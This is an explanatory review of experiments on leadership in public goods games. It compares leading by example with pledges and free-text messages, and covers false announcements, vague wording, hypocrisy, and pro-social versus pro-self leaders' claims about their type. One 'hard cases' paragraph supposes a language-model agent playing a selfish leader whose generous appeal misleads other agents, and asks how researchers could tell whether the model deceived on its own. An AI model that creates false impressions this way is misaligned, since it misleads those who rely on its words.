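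Followers also copy leaders who give little, which can leave contributions lower than they would otherwise have been and may be hard to reverse. Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, found that leaders strongly influenced what followers gave at first and what they expected others to give. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one. A leader who starts low and later gives more may therefore find that the group has already settled into giving little. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list this experiment among four in which having a leader go first did not clearly raise contributions.

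### Words and examples in the same game

*Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments* (Dannenberg, 2015) tested both kinds of leadership in groups of four. Players had 25 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. The leader either contributed before the others or made a non-binding pledge before everyone contributed at the same time. Leading by example significantly increased cooperation, while pledges had only small effects.

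Pogrebna and colleagues got a different result in Berlin. They compared announcements, binding first contributions and no leadership, with eight groups in each condition and the same all-or-nothing choice over €10. Judging from players' earnings, each euro in the pot returned about 67 cents to every member.

For another experiment in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, researchers recruited 480 students at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas. Groups of six played for 20 rounds, and each member chose a contribution from 0 to 9. The leader was the member with the best score on a trivia quiz. In some groups the leader contributed first, and in others the leader privately suggested an amount to each member. Half of the design used an ordinary public goods game with a high return of 0.83. The other half used a "weakest link" game, in which the lowest contribution counts, as in the experiment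 by Dong and colleagues.

The table gives average contributions as a share of the most that members could give.

| Game | No leader | Leader uses words | Leader gives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, all or nothing | about 33% | 62% | 57% |
| US, public goods game | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| US, weakest link | 50% | 84% | 79% |

In the weakest-link game, both kinds of leadership helped a great deal. Nobody wants to give less than the others, so the group mainly needs a shared target, which a suggestion can supply. Words had a slight advantage in the first round, when leaders suggested 8.0 on average, while leaders who had to commit their own contribution began with 6.6. A leader who gives 9 wastes money if a single follower gives less, but a leader who only suggests 9 can still give less.

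In the American public goods game, the small differences between the conditions could easily be due to chance. Members gave about 7 out of 9 in the early rounds, which left a leader little room to raise contributions. Leaders who gave first contributed 7.7 and their followers only 6.4, so some followers took advantage of the leader's example.

The high return cannot fully explain why pledges had little effect in Dannenberg's experiment but a large one in Berlin, because words had no clear effect in the American game, where the return was even higher. The Berlin players could give only everything or nothing, so announcing a contribution always meant announcing a full one. With eight groups in each condition, one or two unusual groups could also have shifted the averages considerably.

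The Berlin experiment is especially useful because it records who profited from the words.

| Berlin, average per round | Leader announces | Leader gives first |
|---|---|---|
| Amount announced | €8.06 | no announcement |
| Leader gives | €4.25 | €5.13 |
| Each follower gives | €7.21 | €6.00 |
| Leader earns | €18.21 | €16.33 |
| Each follower earns | €15.23 | €15.45 |

Followers gave more after an announcement than after an example, mainly because leaders announced far more than they were willing to commit. Giving more did not increase the followers' earnings. Leaders who announced earned about €3 more than their followers. Leaders who gave first earned only slightly more than theirs, and that small difference could be due to chance. The same people played both roles, so leaders were not simply a more selfish group.

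Leaders announced a contribution about 129 times and failed to make it 62 times, or nearly half. They did this more often in the early and late rounds than in the middle. Six of the 24 participants in this condition never contributed, and they were the closest to purely selfish leaders in the experiment. Each falsely announced a contribution in at least half of the rounds they led, and two did so every time.

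Followers also reacted differently to a broken promise than to a leader who openly gave nothing. When a leader who moved first gave nothing, followers were less likely to contribute in that round but more likely to contribute in the next, under a newly drawn leader. Pogrebna and colleagues suggest that followers were trying to repair the damage. Followers did not respond this way after a leader broke a promise.

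### Why free text can do more than a number

The leaders in these experiments could communicate little more than an amount. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one randomly chosen group member send a written message to the other three, who could not reply. The leader could write anything except threats, offers of side-payments and clues to their own identity. Like Dannenberg's, the experiment used groups of four, ten rounds, 25 tokens and a return of 0.4.

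Groups without messages gave 12.3 tokens on average. Groups with a message before every round gave 22.2, and groups with a single message before the first round gave 21.8. In each of the two conditions with messages, 10 of the 18 groups gave everything in each of the first nine rounds. Among groups without messages, giving started at 57 per cent of the endowment and fell to 19 per cent by the last round.

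The researchers also tested games played only once, where a leader cannot benefit later from building trust. A free-text message raised average giving from 6.9 tokens to 14.6, so messages still worked, though less well than in repeated games.

Promises can't explain most of this. None of the 18 leaders who sent a single message before ten rounds of play promised a specific contribution, and only 2 of the 18 who wrote every round did so in their first message. In the one-round games, 3 of the 8 leaders made a promise. Nearly all leaders named an amount for everyone to contribute and stressed that everyone had to go along with it. Most proposed giving all 25 tokens, and most worked out what each member would earn.

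Followers who see only a pledge of 25 tokens learn what one player plans to give. A leader who can write free text can also explain that each of the four members ends with 40 tokens if everyone gives everything and with 25 if nobody gives anything. Followers then learn what to do and why, and they know the others have read the same explanation. Koukoumelis and colleagues think this may activate a norm of cooperation, or make the game feel like a stag hunt, in which people want to match each other's choices.

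Groups tended to give everything when the leader's message combined a proposal to give the full amount, an appeal for everyone to conform and, in the single-message groups, a calculation of earnings. But the researchers let leaders choose their own words instead of assigning them arguments at random, so the groups that received these messages may have differed in other ways.

Other evidence suggests that exchanging numbers alone does little to raise contributions. Pogrebna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) in which all group members could communicate. Groups cooperated more when members talked face to face or chatted by computer, but exchanging only numbers by computer had no effect on contributions.

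Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011) found that a human leader's suggested contribution influenced group members whether the leader was elected or chosen at random, but an identical suggestion from a computer did not. The human leader's suggestion also acted as an upper limit on what members gave, so a low suggestion may hold back followers who would have given more.

Leaders in the free-text experiment had a strong incentive to cheat. A leader who persuaded the other three to give everything while giving nothing would earn 55 tokens that round instead of 40. After each round, players saw the four contributions sorted by size, so they could notice a shortfall but not tell whose it was. Still, many groups reached full contributions, which means that most leaders gave what they recommended, at least until the last round, and that the high averages come mostly from leaders who meant what they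 wrote.

In the first round, one group's leader gave less than it had suggested, but the group still gave everything in the next three rounds. When the leader tried to free ride a second time, the group's contributions fell sharply. One group can't establish a pattern, but this case shows that a leader's appeal can remain persuasive after the leader fails to follow it once.

### When followers can see what the leader gives

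Leaders take a risk by giving advice if followers can compare it with what the leaders contribute. *Raising the price of talk* (Houser, Levy and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a public goods game in which leaders sent non-binding suggestions to their groups. The experiment varied how easily members could find out what the leader had done. Suggestions encouraged cooperation in every condition, but both leaders and followers were more likely to act on them when the leader's behavior was easy to see. Groups in that condition cooperated and earned more, and their members' contributions were more alike.

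Visibility could have this effect because leaders may give more when they know others will check, and because followers may trust a suggestion more when they know the leader expects to be checked. The two reinforce each other, since a follower who sees the leader act on the suggestion also has an example to match.

The risk to the leader can be expressed as a price. Suppose a leader in the five-player game tells everyone to give 20 tokens and then gives less. It saves 0.68 for every token by which it falls short. If followers notice, they withhold some tokens in later rounds, and the leader loses 0.32 for each of those:

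saving = 0.68 × shortfall

expected price = 0.32 × chance that followers notice × tokens they later withhold

A leader who gives nothing saves 13.6 tokens. If followers are certain to notice, they have to withhold 42.5 tokens in total to cancel that saving, or a little over 2 tokens per round from each of four followers over five rounds. If they have only an even chance of noticing, they have to withhold twice as much when they do. If they never see what the leader gives, the leader keeps the whole saving, however angry they would have been.

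The leader's words are still cheap talk, because the leader loses only through what listeners do next. Unlike an example, a visible suggestion can mislead followers for a round, since they contribute before they can check whether the leader's spending matches it. In the last round, followers can't punish a mismatch because they have no later contributions to withhold.

Visible contributions also make it harder for leaders to escape blame through careful wording. A leader who says "we should all give 20" and then gives 5 has not broken a promise, but followers can see the difference. If they judge it as they would a broken promise, the careful wording does little to protect the leader.

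Letting followers see what a leader gives is not enough to keep the leader honest if the leader can avoid the consequences of a broken promise. In Berlin, every member learned after each round who had led and what that leader had announced and given, yet leaders still broke nearly half of their promises. Leaders were drawn at random, so someone who had just broken their word had only a one-in-three chance of leading the next round, and much of the resulting loss of trust fell on whoever led next. Followers did keep some track of individuals, and gave more to the pot under leaders who had broken fewer promises. A permanent leader would have faced more of the lost trust. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled experiments on leading by example, groups with a permanent leader gave about 13 to 17 percentage points more than groups whose leader changed, although the experiments differed in other ways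 too.

Leaders might not volunteer to give first. When Dannenberg let players choose whether and how to lead, only a few chose to lead by example, and most made a pledge or did not lead. Those who chose to give first were particularly cooperative, so followers could learn something about them from that choice. But players also gave more when the rules required them to lead by example. A group that makes its leader contribute first, in public, can therefore get more from leaders who would rather talk.

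## Four ways a leader's words and actions can differ

A leader who urges others to give and then gives little often has not lied, because calling for generosity is not a promise to give. The Berlin leaders who announced a contribution and did not make it did break their word. Leaders make four kinds of statement about a shared fund, and each can conflict with a different fact.

| Statement | Example | What would contradict it | Can it be a lie? |
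|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | "I will give 15" | The leader gives less than 15 | Yes, if the leader never meant to give 15 |
| Appeal | "We must all put the fund first" | Nothing makes it false, but a leader who could give and doesn't acts against it | No, only hypocritical |
| Self-description | "I care about this group" | The leader harms the group even when sparing it would cost almost nothing | Yes, if the leader knows it doesn't care |
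| Report | "I took only 5" | The record shows more than 5 | Yes, if the leader knows the true figure |

Reports are the simplest case, because they are claims about facts already settled when the leader speaks. A leader who took 12 and says "I took only 5" has lied unless it miscounted. Claims about the fund, such as how much each token returns, are also reports.

A pledge is about the future, so a leader lies when it pledges something it doesn't intend to do. A leader who says "I will give 15" while planning to give 3 is lying, even if it later relents and gives 15. If it meant to give 15 but later changed its plan and gave 3, it broke a promise but did not lie. Contributions alone don't show whether a leader lied or changed its plan. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what the leader intended when it spoke, such as a private plan, a choice it had already made, or a long record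 of making the same promise and not keeping it. Two of the Berlin players had such a record, falsely announcing a contribution every time they led.

Self-descriptions are the hardest to check, because one small contribution does not show that a leader is indifferent to the group. In the five-player game, even most pro-social leaders have reason to give nothing. Chai's experiment avoids this problem because Chai can compare a leader's claimed type with the leader's test score.

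An appeal tells people what they ought to do, so it cannot be a lie. But it is hypocritical if the leader only appears to meet the standard it sets for others. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* gives the example of a politician who condemns breaches of Covid-19 restrictions as selfish and then breaks the same rules for personal benefit.

The word "we" makes an appeal sound like a pledge. Saying "We must all put the fund first" instead of "You must all put the fund first" applies the standard to the leader too, and followers will probably expect a leader to follow a standard it endorses. But the leader has not named an amount or said that it will do anything. It could add "though I can't give anything this month" without contradicting the appeal, whereas adding that to "I will give 15" would take the pledge back. A leader who chooses "we" so that followers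 will expect a contribution it does not plan to make deceives them without lying, because deception means deliberately causing a false belief, whether or not the words are false.

### Lying about the fund and lying about one's own contribution

If people disliked all lies equally, it would not matter much whether a leader made a false pledge or a false report. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, found that it does matter. Participants at Tilburg University played 21 rounds in pairs, changing partners every round. Each player either contributed or did not, and earned

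payoff = 40 × [1 − own contribution + s × (own contribution + 2 × partner's contribution)]

where a contribution counts as 1 and the return s was 0, 0.75 or 1.5 with equal chances. Only one player in each pair, the leader, knew the return.

A contribution is wasted when the return is low and is always worthwhile when the return is high. The conflict arises at the intermediate return of 0.75, where each player earns 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns 30 and the other earns 100. A selfish follower who knows nothing about the return should not contribute, but one who learns only that it is not low should contribute.

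The leader wants to sound encouraging whenever the return is intermediate or high. Some leaders had to send a message about the return, and others about whether they were contributing. If lying bothers leaders only slightly, both groups should behave the same way. When the return is intermediate, the first group should exaggerate it, the second should falsely announce a contribution, and both should then contribute nothing.

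The table shows behavior in the last 11 rounds, when players had experience. It includes a version with no messages, a version in which the follower saw the leader's actual choice, and a version that Serra-Garcia and colleagues added later, in which leaders chose first and then reported their choice.

| What the follower learns | Leader contributes at the intermediate return | Follower contributes, at any return |
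|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 39% |
| A message about the return | 14% | 61% after "high" |
| A message about the leader's choice | 33% | 53% after "I contribute" |
| A report on a choice already made | 18% | 49% after "I have contributed" |
| The leader's actual choice | 81% | 88% after a contribution |

Leaders contributed more than twice as often when they had to talk about their own choice as when they had to talk about the return. They also told the truth more often, in 41 per cent of cases compared with 21 per cent. Most still took advantage of the follower. Judging by the figures, about two thirds of the leaders who said "I contribute" at the intermediate return did not contribute.

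One possible reason is that these leaders gave up fewer points by being honest. They earned 90 points instead of 100 if they contributed what they had announced. A leader who talked about the return could be honest only by admitting that it was intermediate, and a selfish follower would then keep their points and leave the leader with 40. So someone willing to give up 10 points to avoid lying, but not 60, would be honest only about their own choice.

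The later version tested this explanation by having leaders report "I have contributed", a statement they could also make true for 10 points but which no longer resembled a promise. Contributions fell back to 18 per cent. At the intermediate return, leaders sent this report 88 per cent of the time, so at least four in five of the reports were false. Serra-Garcia and colleagues conclude that people dislike breaking a promise more than misstating a fact. The evidence is suggestive, since a drop this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is right, followers who cannot see what a leader gives should trust "I will give" a little more than "I gave".

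Followers responded less to a leader's words than to a visible contribution, although the statement "I contribute" was about as informative about the return as the contribution itself. They may have wanted to avoid contributing alone if the leader had lied. This distrust hurt leaders, who averaged 73 points a round when they could only announce their choice and 90 when followers could see it.

### When leaders can be vague

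Leaders who dislike lying may look for words that are neither false nor informative. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) gave some leaders this option in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*. The payoffs were the same, but followers always saw whether the leader had contributed, and messages were only about the return. Some leaders had to name a single return, while others could name any combination, such as "intermediate or high", or send a blank message. Thirty-two people played each version.

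When the return was intermediate and leaders had to be precise, they called it high in 63 per cent of messages and gave the true value in 28 per cent. When they could be vague, they called it high in only about 28 per cent of messages and sent vague or blank ones 40 per cent of the time. They still gave the true value in 28 per cent, so vague messages replaced lies but not honest answers.

A vague message can hide an intermediate return only if leaders also send it when the return is high. But when the return was high, leaders said so plainly in 78 per cent of their messages, so followers could have learned to treat a vague message as a sign that it was not. Yet after a leader contributed, followers also contributed 71 per cent of the time if the message was "intermediate or high" and 79 per cent of the time if it was blank. Neither rate was significantly lower than the 87 per cent after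 "high".

When leaders had to send precise messages, followers paid attention to them. They matched the leader's contribution 84 per cent of the time after "high" but only 33 per cent of the time after "intermediate". When leaders could be vague, with eight possible messages instead of three, followers seem to have ignored the messages and looked only at the leader's contribution. Total earnings were about the same with precise messages, vague messages or none.

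These leaders were vague about the fund, but everyone could see how much they gave. An appeal such as "we must all do our part" is vague about the leader's own contribution, which followers cannot see. When the words tell them little, they cannot judge by what the leader gave instead.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

An appeal cannot be a lie, but a leader who fails to live up to one may be disliked more than a liar. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that when someone condemns others' conduct, people take it as a claim about the speaker's own conduct. On this view, people dislike hypocrites for giving a false impression of themselves, rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed.

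In the first of five studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read four stories about possible misconduct, including an employee missing a deadline on a team project and a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that".

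The third study compared two characters who illegally downloaded music. Readers had a lower opinion of the one who condemned downloading than of the one who falsely denied doing it. This fits the second study, because the stronger claim to virtue also lowered readers' opinion more when it turned out to be false.

Jordan and colleagues then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behavior but admit that they sometimes engage in it. Readers judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. This result counts against the idea that people object to inconsistency, because honest hypocrites still break the rule they defend. In the final study, readers did not forgive characters who admitted to a different but equally serious fault, so an admission helped only when it corrected the false impression that the character avoided the behavior they condemned.

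A leader who has held back could still appeal for contributions without deceiving anyone by saying, "People who hold back are hurting the fund, and I have held back too." A selfish leader has a reason to leave out the second half, since followers who expect others to match their contributions may give less after hearing it.

The participants in these studies judged fictional characters and had no money at stake. The stories also involved condemnation, whereas a leader who says "we must all put the fund first" condemns nobody. The results therefore apply best to leaders who shame members for giving too little.

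People sometimes prefer the less consistent speaker. *Being Dishonest About Dishonesty* (2021) reports five studies with 3,080 participants, who rewarded people more for saying "Lying is never okay" and lying anyway than for saying "Lying is sometimes okay" and acting accordingly. Participants treated the strict statement as evidence of good character, even though they saw the hypocrisy. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, likewise conclude that people only sometimes judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers.

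The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A hypocrite can look worse than someone who does wrong quietly and still look better than someone who openly defends a low standard. A leader who gives 5 tokens might therefore do better by saying "everyone must always give generously" than by saying "give what suits you", even if followers know how much the leader gave.

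*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* attributes the dislike of hypocrites to a society's need for reliable moral signals. Followers who kept admiring a stingy leader for professing high standards would do little to keep those signals reliable.

### Hard cases

In some situations, even a clear gap between a leader's words and its contribution does not settle whether it deceived anyone.

Circumstances can change between the speech and the decision. Suppose a leader with 20 tokens pledges 15, then loses 12 and gives the remaining 8. The pledge was a lie only if the leader already knew it would lose the tokens or had never meant to give 15. But even if the pledge was honest, the leader deceived the followers if it learned of the loss before they decided and kept quiet, because it let them act on a pledge it knew it could not keep.

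A leader may also contribute by organizing the work, which a record of tokens does not show. In the five-player game, suppose the followers give all 80 of their tokens, the leader gives none, and the leader's planning raises the multiplier from 1.6 to 2. Each follower then receives 32 tokens from the pot instead of 25.6. The extra 6.4 is what each would have gained if the leader had given 20 tokens at the original multiplier. This leader has lived up to "we must all put the fund first", though not to "I will give 20". Before accepting the work as a contribution, one would need to know whether it helped, how much effort it took, and whether the followers understood in advance that the leader would contribute work instead of tokens. If the leader refused to accept the same excuse from a follower, that would be a reason to doubt it.

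Wealth also affects whether a leader's spending matches its words. A leader that gives all of its 5 tokens contributes less than a follower that gives 10 out of 20, but sacrifices more. If the leader asked everyone to give what they could, it has done so itself. If it said "we must each give 15", it asked for more than it could give, and whether this misled the followers depends on whether they knew how little it had. A leader can also pretend to be poor. "I have only 5 left" is a report, so it is a lie if the leader knows that it has 20.

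In the most awkward case, a selfish appeal benefits everyone. If followers give everything and the leader gives nothing, each follower earns 25.6, compared with 20 if nobody gives. Followers may have no complaint about the result, but their gain does not show that the leader was honest. If they gave because they thought the leader would also give 20, they expected to earn 32 each. To tell whether this false impression changed their choice, one would need to know whether they would have given had they known the leader's plan. If so, it made no difference, although the leader may still have tried to create it.

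Even an outright lie can help both sides. In the experiment on vague wording, both players could earn 90 points if the leader contributed at the intermediate return and called it high. If the leader had admitted the true return, a selfish follower would have kept their points, and a leader who expected this would have done the same, leaving each with 40. Before the return is drawn, a follower can be better off with a leader who exaggerates. But once the leader has contributed, a follower who knows the truth can earn 100 by holding back, 10 more than by believing the lie and contributing. Many people avoid lies even when both sides would gain. Serra-Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy (2009) in which at least 39 per cent of participants avoided such lies.

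The last case is a language-model agent told to play a selfish character, like the leader in the Mars game. If the other agents took its appeal to mean it would contribute, it misled them, whatever the reason for its behavior. Whether this shows that the model tends to deceive depends on the researchers' instructions. If they told it to hide its selfishness, the deception was part of the role. If they told it only how much weight to put on others' rewards, the model came up with the generous words on its own. To tell which happened, one would need the full instructions, any plan the agent wrote before it spoke, and a record of what the same model says when it plays a generous leader. If the generous leader makes the same appeal, the model may talk this way at any meeting, and not to hide a selfish plan.

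## Selfish and pro-social leaders: what they claim and what they give

Researchers can test whether selfish leaders talk differently from generous ones by measuring people's social value orientation before putting them in charge. Several experiments compare what pro-self and pro-social people give or take as leaders. In one, leaders can also tell their followers which type they are, truthfully or not.

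### What office does to giving

Harrell and Simpson (2016), in *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership*, first had groups play a public goods game without punishment. They then gave the power to punish either to all members or to a single leader, who was pro-social in some groups and pro-self in others. Pro-social leaders contributed more after taking charge than before, and pro-self leaders contributed less.

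Power widened the existing difference between what pro-self and pro-social leaders gave. One likely reason is that nobody could punish the leader, so a pro-self leader could stop giving without being fined. Pro-social leaders may have felt safer giving a lot because they could punish anyone who took advantage. What leaders gave influenced their followers, and groups with pro-social leaders produced substantially more than groups with pro-self ones. They even did better than groups in which every member could punish.

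Leaders also tend to take more from a shared stock. In *When and why leaders put themselves first*, De Cremer and van Dijk (2005) told 81 students that they shared 900 Dutch guilders (409 euros) with four other people, and that everyone would get nothing if the group took too much. The researchers randomly labelled each student a leader or a follower, and every student believed they were the first to take. An equal share was 180 guilders, but followers took an average of 188 and leaders 205. Leaders also felt more entitled to an extra share (5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for followers).

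In a second study, all 67 students were leaders. Those who heard they had scored well on a test of managerial skills took more than those who heard they had scored badly. A random title was enough to make people take more, and apparent merit added to the effect.

In two further experiments, van Dijk and de Cremer (2006, *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources*) found that pro-self leaders took more than pro-social leaders, while pro-self and pro-social followers took similar amounts. Feelings of entitlement again helped to explain the difference. A pro-self member who takes no more than others as a follower may therefore take more as a leader.

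Leaders who feel entitled to more can urge others to hold back without feeling hypocritical, because they think their responsibility earns them an exception. Followers may disagree, and how the leader got the job affects what followers will tolerate. In *Leader-follower effects in resource dilemmas* (2008), people were more accepting of an appointed leader who broke a norm than of an elected one.

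### Who claims to be pro-social

Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in a social dilemma*, studied what happens when leaders describe their own type, pro-self or pro-social. An earlier version, in Chai's thesis, reports an experiment with 613 employed people in the UK. They took the slider test online, learned which type it classed them as, and then played a public goods game once in groups of four. Each player had 5 tokens, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member.

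Every player made decisions for both roles before the computer chose the leaders. Players chose how much they would contribute as leader, then stated how much they would give as follower for each combination of leader contribution and message. The three possible messages were that the leader is pro-social, that the leader is pro-self, or that the leader's type will not be revealed.

The three versions of the game differed in how the message was chosen:

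- **Truth:** the computer revealed the leader's true type with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise revealed nothing.
- **Hide:** the leader chose between revealing their true type and revealing nothing.
- **Lie:** the leader could send any of the three messages, true or false.

The table shows how many leaders sent each message and how much they gave on average.

| Version and leader's type | "Pro-social" | Not revealed | "Pro-self" |
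|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, pro-social | 87 gave 3.94 | 40 gave 4.10 | – |
| Truth, pro-self | – | 20 gave 3.45 | 53 gave 2.89 |
| Hide, pro-social | 104 gave 4.08 | 35 gave 3.31 | – |
| Hide, pro-self | – | 47 gave 2.66 | 20 gave 3.65 |
| Lie, pro-social | 113 gave 3.88 | 27 gave 3.93 | 1 gave 4.00 |
| Lie, pro-self | 34 gave 2.97 | 24 gave 2.88 | 8 gave 3.13 |

When leaders could lie, 113 of the 141 pro-social leaders and 34 of the 66 pro-self leaders claimed to be pro-social. The claim cost no tokens, so a leader who cared only about tokens had no reason to avoid it. Yet nearly half of the pro-self leaders didn't make the claim, and most of those hid their type rather than admit to being pro-self. This fits the earlier evidence that many people who dislike lying are still happy to be vague.

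Pro-self leaders who claimed to be pro-social gave 0.91 tokens less than pro-social leaders who made the same claim. These pro-self leaders gave about as much as pro-self leaders who hid their type, so making the claim does not seem to have made them give more. They still gave about 60 per cent of what they had.

Some of them may not have been lying. They had all just seen their test result, but they may have disagreed with it. In another of Chai's experiments, the test classed 137 people as pro-self, and 43 of them had expected to be classed as pro-social.

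A leader's claim to be pro-social was slightly informative. Chai and Cartwright had predicted that it would be uninformative, because every leader would make it if lying was possible. The next table gives the share of leaders who sent each message that were pro-social.

| Version | All leaders | "Pro-social" | Not revealed | "Pro-self" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Hide | 67% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
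| Lie | 68% | 77% | 53% | 11% |

A follower who heard the claim in the Lie version should have raised their estimate that the leader was pro-social from 68 to 77 per cent. In the Hide version, silence should have made followers suspicious, because a pro-social leader could prove their type by revealing it. But a quarter of pro-social leaders stayed silent. They gave less than the pro-social leaders who revealed their type, and may have wanted to avoid a label that would make others expect more of them.

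### How followers responded

Followers gave more when the leader gave more. At each level of leader contribution, they gave most after the message "pro-social" and least after "pro-self". The table compares the "pro-social" message with no information about the leader's type. The figures are averages over the three versions, adjusted for differences in players' backgrounds.

| Leader gives | Each follower gives, type not revealed | Each follower gives, "pro-social" | Difference |
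|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 2.41 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 3.04 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 4.23 | 0.52 |

Followers responded much more to what the leader gave than to what the leader claimed. When the leader's type was hidden, each follower gave about 2.5 tokens more if the leader gave 5 tokens instead of nothing, while the leader's claim never added much more than 0.5 tokens. The claim had the least effect when the leader gave nothing and the most when the leader gave everything.

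These averages also show what a selfish leader should have done. If the leader gives a and each of the three followers gives f, then

leader's earnings = 5 − a + 0.4 × (a + 3f)

Even a leader who cared only about tokens would do best by claiming to be pro-social and then giving all 5 tokens, which would earn them 7.08. Giving all 5 with their type hidden would earn them 6.45. A leader who gave nothing would earn 6.63 after claiming to be pro-social and 6.46 with their type hidden.

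That result depends on followers seeing the leader's contribution. If they could not see it, a selfish leader would do better to make the claim and keep the tokens. Followers would then have to guess the leader's contribution from the claim, which might make them respond to it more strongly or trust it less. The experiment cannot show which, so it provides little evidence about leaders who can hide their spending.

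Most followers ignored the message. Only about 30 per cent gave more after a more favourable one, so the averages in the table reflect large reactions by a minority. When the leader gave 5 tokens, the followers who responded to "pro-social" must have added more than one and a half tokens each, on average, to produce an average difference of 0.52 across all followers.

Followers also gave about the same after a "pro-social" claim whether or not it could be false. Averaged over all leader contributions, they gave 2.74 tokens in the Lie version, 2.72 in the Hide version and 2.80 in the Truth version, and these differences were not statistically significant. It would have been reasonable to give slightly less in the Lie version, where about a quarter of the claims were false, and an experiment of this size could easily miss such a small difference. But followers also responded similarly to silence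 in all three versions, giving 2.42 tokens in both the Lie and Hide versions and 2.52 in the Truth version, even though silence was a bad sign about the leader only when the leader had chosen it.

The design may have contributed to this. Each player saw only one version of the rules but responded to all three messages, so it was much easier to notice how the messages differed than how reliable any one of them was. When followers didn't know the leader's type, they seem to have assumed it matched their own. Pro-self followers responded much as they did to a pro-self leader, while pro-social followers responded as they did to a pro-social one. Earlier studies had also found that people tend to expect others to be like themselves.

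### Why the claim works when followers can see the contribution

It is odd that followers responded to the leader's character. They played only once and knew exactly what the leader had given, so the leader's character could not affect their earnings. Chai and Cartwright explain the response by what followers expect of one another.

The proposed explanation involves two kinds of belief. A first-order belief is what a follower expects the other followers to give. A second-order belief is what a follower thinks the others expect him or her to give. All three followers hear that the leader is pro-social, and each may then think that people in this group give. Followers who want to match the others then give more, as do those who would feel guilty about letting the others down.

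The effect of guilt can be written as

follower's utility = tokens earned − δ × (expected contribution − actual contribution)

where the last term applies only if the follower gives less than they think others expect, and δ is the strength of the guilt. Holding back a token gains the follower 0.6 on net. If δ is above 0.6, the follower therefore gives as much as they think others expect, and if it is below 0.6, they give nothing. Suppose the leader's claim raises the expected contribution from 3 tokens to 4. A follower who is prone to guilt will then give one more token, even if they privately doubt the claim, as long as they think the others expect more because of it.

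This could explain why it mattered so little whether leaders could lie. It also fits the experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which investors followed advice that contained no new information about the project.

A rival explanation is that people follow their own standard of what someone like them should give, regardless of what others expect. Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information*, compared the two explanations by telling some players privately whether they were pro-self or pro-social. If people follow a personal standard based on what similar people do, players told they are pro-self should give less, and those told they are pro-social should give more. If people respond to one another's expectations, the labels should have no effect, because nobody else knows about them.

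The thesis version of this experiment had 342 players, in groups of four with 20 tokens each. As leaders, pro-social players gave about 3 tokens more than pro-self players, or about 2 more after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. But telling players their type had no significant effect on what either type gave, as leaders or as followers. In another experiment in the thesis, players learned the types of other members of their group, which changed their contributions. Contributions rose most when a pro-social manager was at the centre of the network that carried the information.

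Together these results favour the account based on expectations, but players may instead have dismissed a private label from a short test. Neither the experiment on private labels nor the one on leaders' claims asked players how much they expected others to give, so there is no direct evidence that a leader's claim changed those expectations.

Any such effect might not last, because followers in Gächter and Renner's experiment came to watch one another more than they watched the leader. Chai's players met only once, so followers had no chance to discover a false claim and respond to it. In the Berlin experiment, which ran for many rounds, broken promises lowered later giving.

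The leaders also chose their messages from a fixed menu. In earlier experiments, leaders who could write freely had a much larger effect, so a persuasive speaker might achieve more than the half token in Chai's data. However, "Your leader is pro-social" referred to a psychological test result and appeared on the screen in standard wording, so followers might give less weight to a leader who simply said, "I care about this group."

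### Whether a group gains when leaders can lie

Chai estimated what whole groups would give by combining players' decisions in simulated groups of four. Groups gave an average of 13.89 out of a possible 20 tokens in the Lie version, 12.68 in the Truth version and 11.28 in the Hide version. The thesis attributes the high total in the Lie version to the number of favourable messages. In that version, 71 per cent of leaders said they were pro-social, compared with 50 per cent in the Hide version. In the Truth version, the computer described 43 per cent of leaders as pro-social.

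According to the abstract of the published paper, cooperation is highest when the truth is revealed and the leader is pro-social. This conclusion seems different from the thesis's because the thesis totals average over both types of leader. For pro-social leaders, the thesis also puts the Truth version first. With a pro-social leader and two pro-social followers among the other three, it estimates a total of 16.15 tokens in the Truth version, compared with 14.88 in the Lie version and 14.49 in the Hide version if the leader claims to be pro-social. The thesis therefore recommends letting leaders say what they like if they are drawn at random, and revealing the truth if the group can select leaders who are likely to be pro-social.

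However, the simulated totals are too unreliable to settle the matter. In the Hide version, groups whose leader stayed silent gave 10.04 tokens on average. Those with no pro-social followers averaged 9.56 and those with one or more averaged at least 12.35, so the overall average is possible only if more than 80 per cent of the groups had no pro-social followers. Two thirds of the players were pro-social, so random draws would produce such groups only about 3 per cent of the time.

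The program printed in the thesis may explain part of the problem. It goes through the possible groups in list order instead of drawing them at random. Each version has more than 60 million possible groups, and Chai reports stopping at around 300,000. If the program ran as printed, the first player on the list was in every group.

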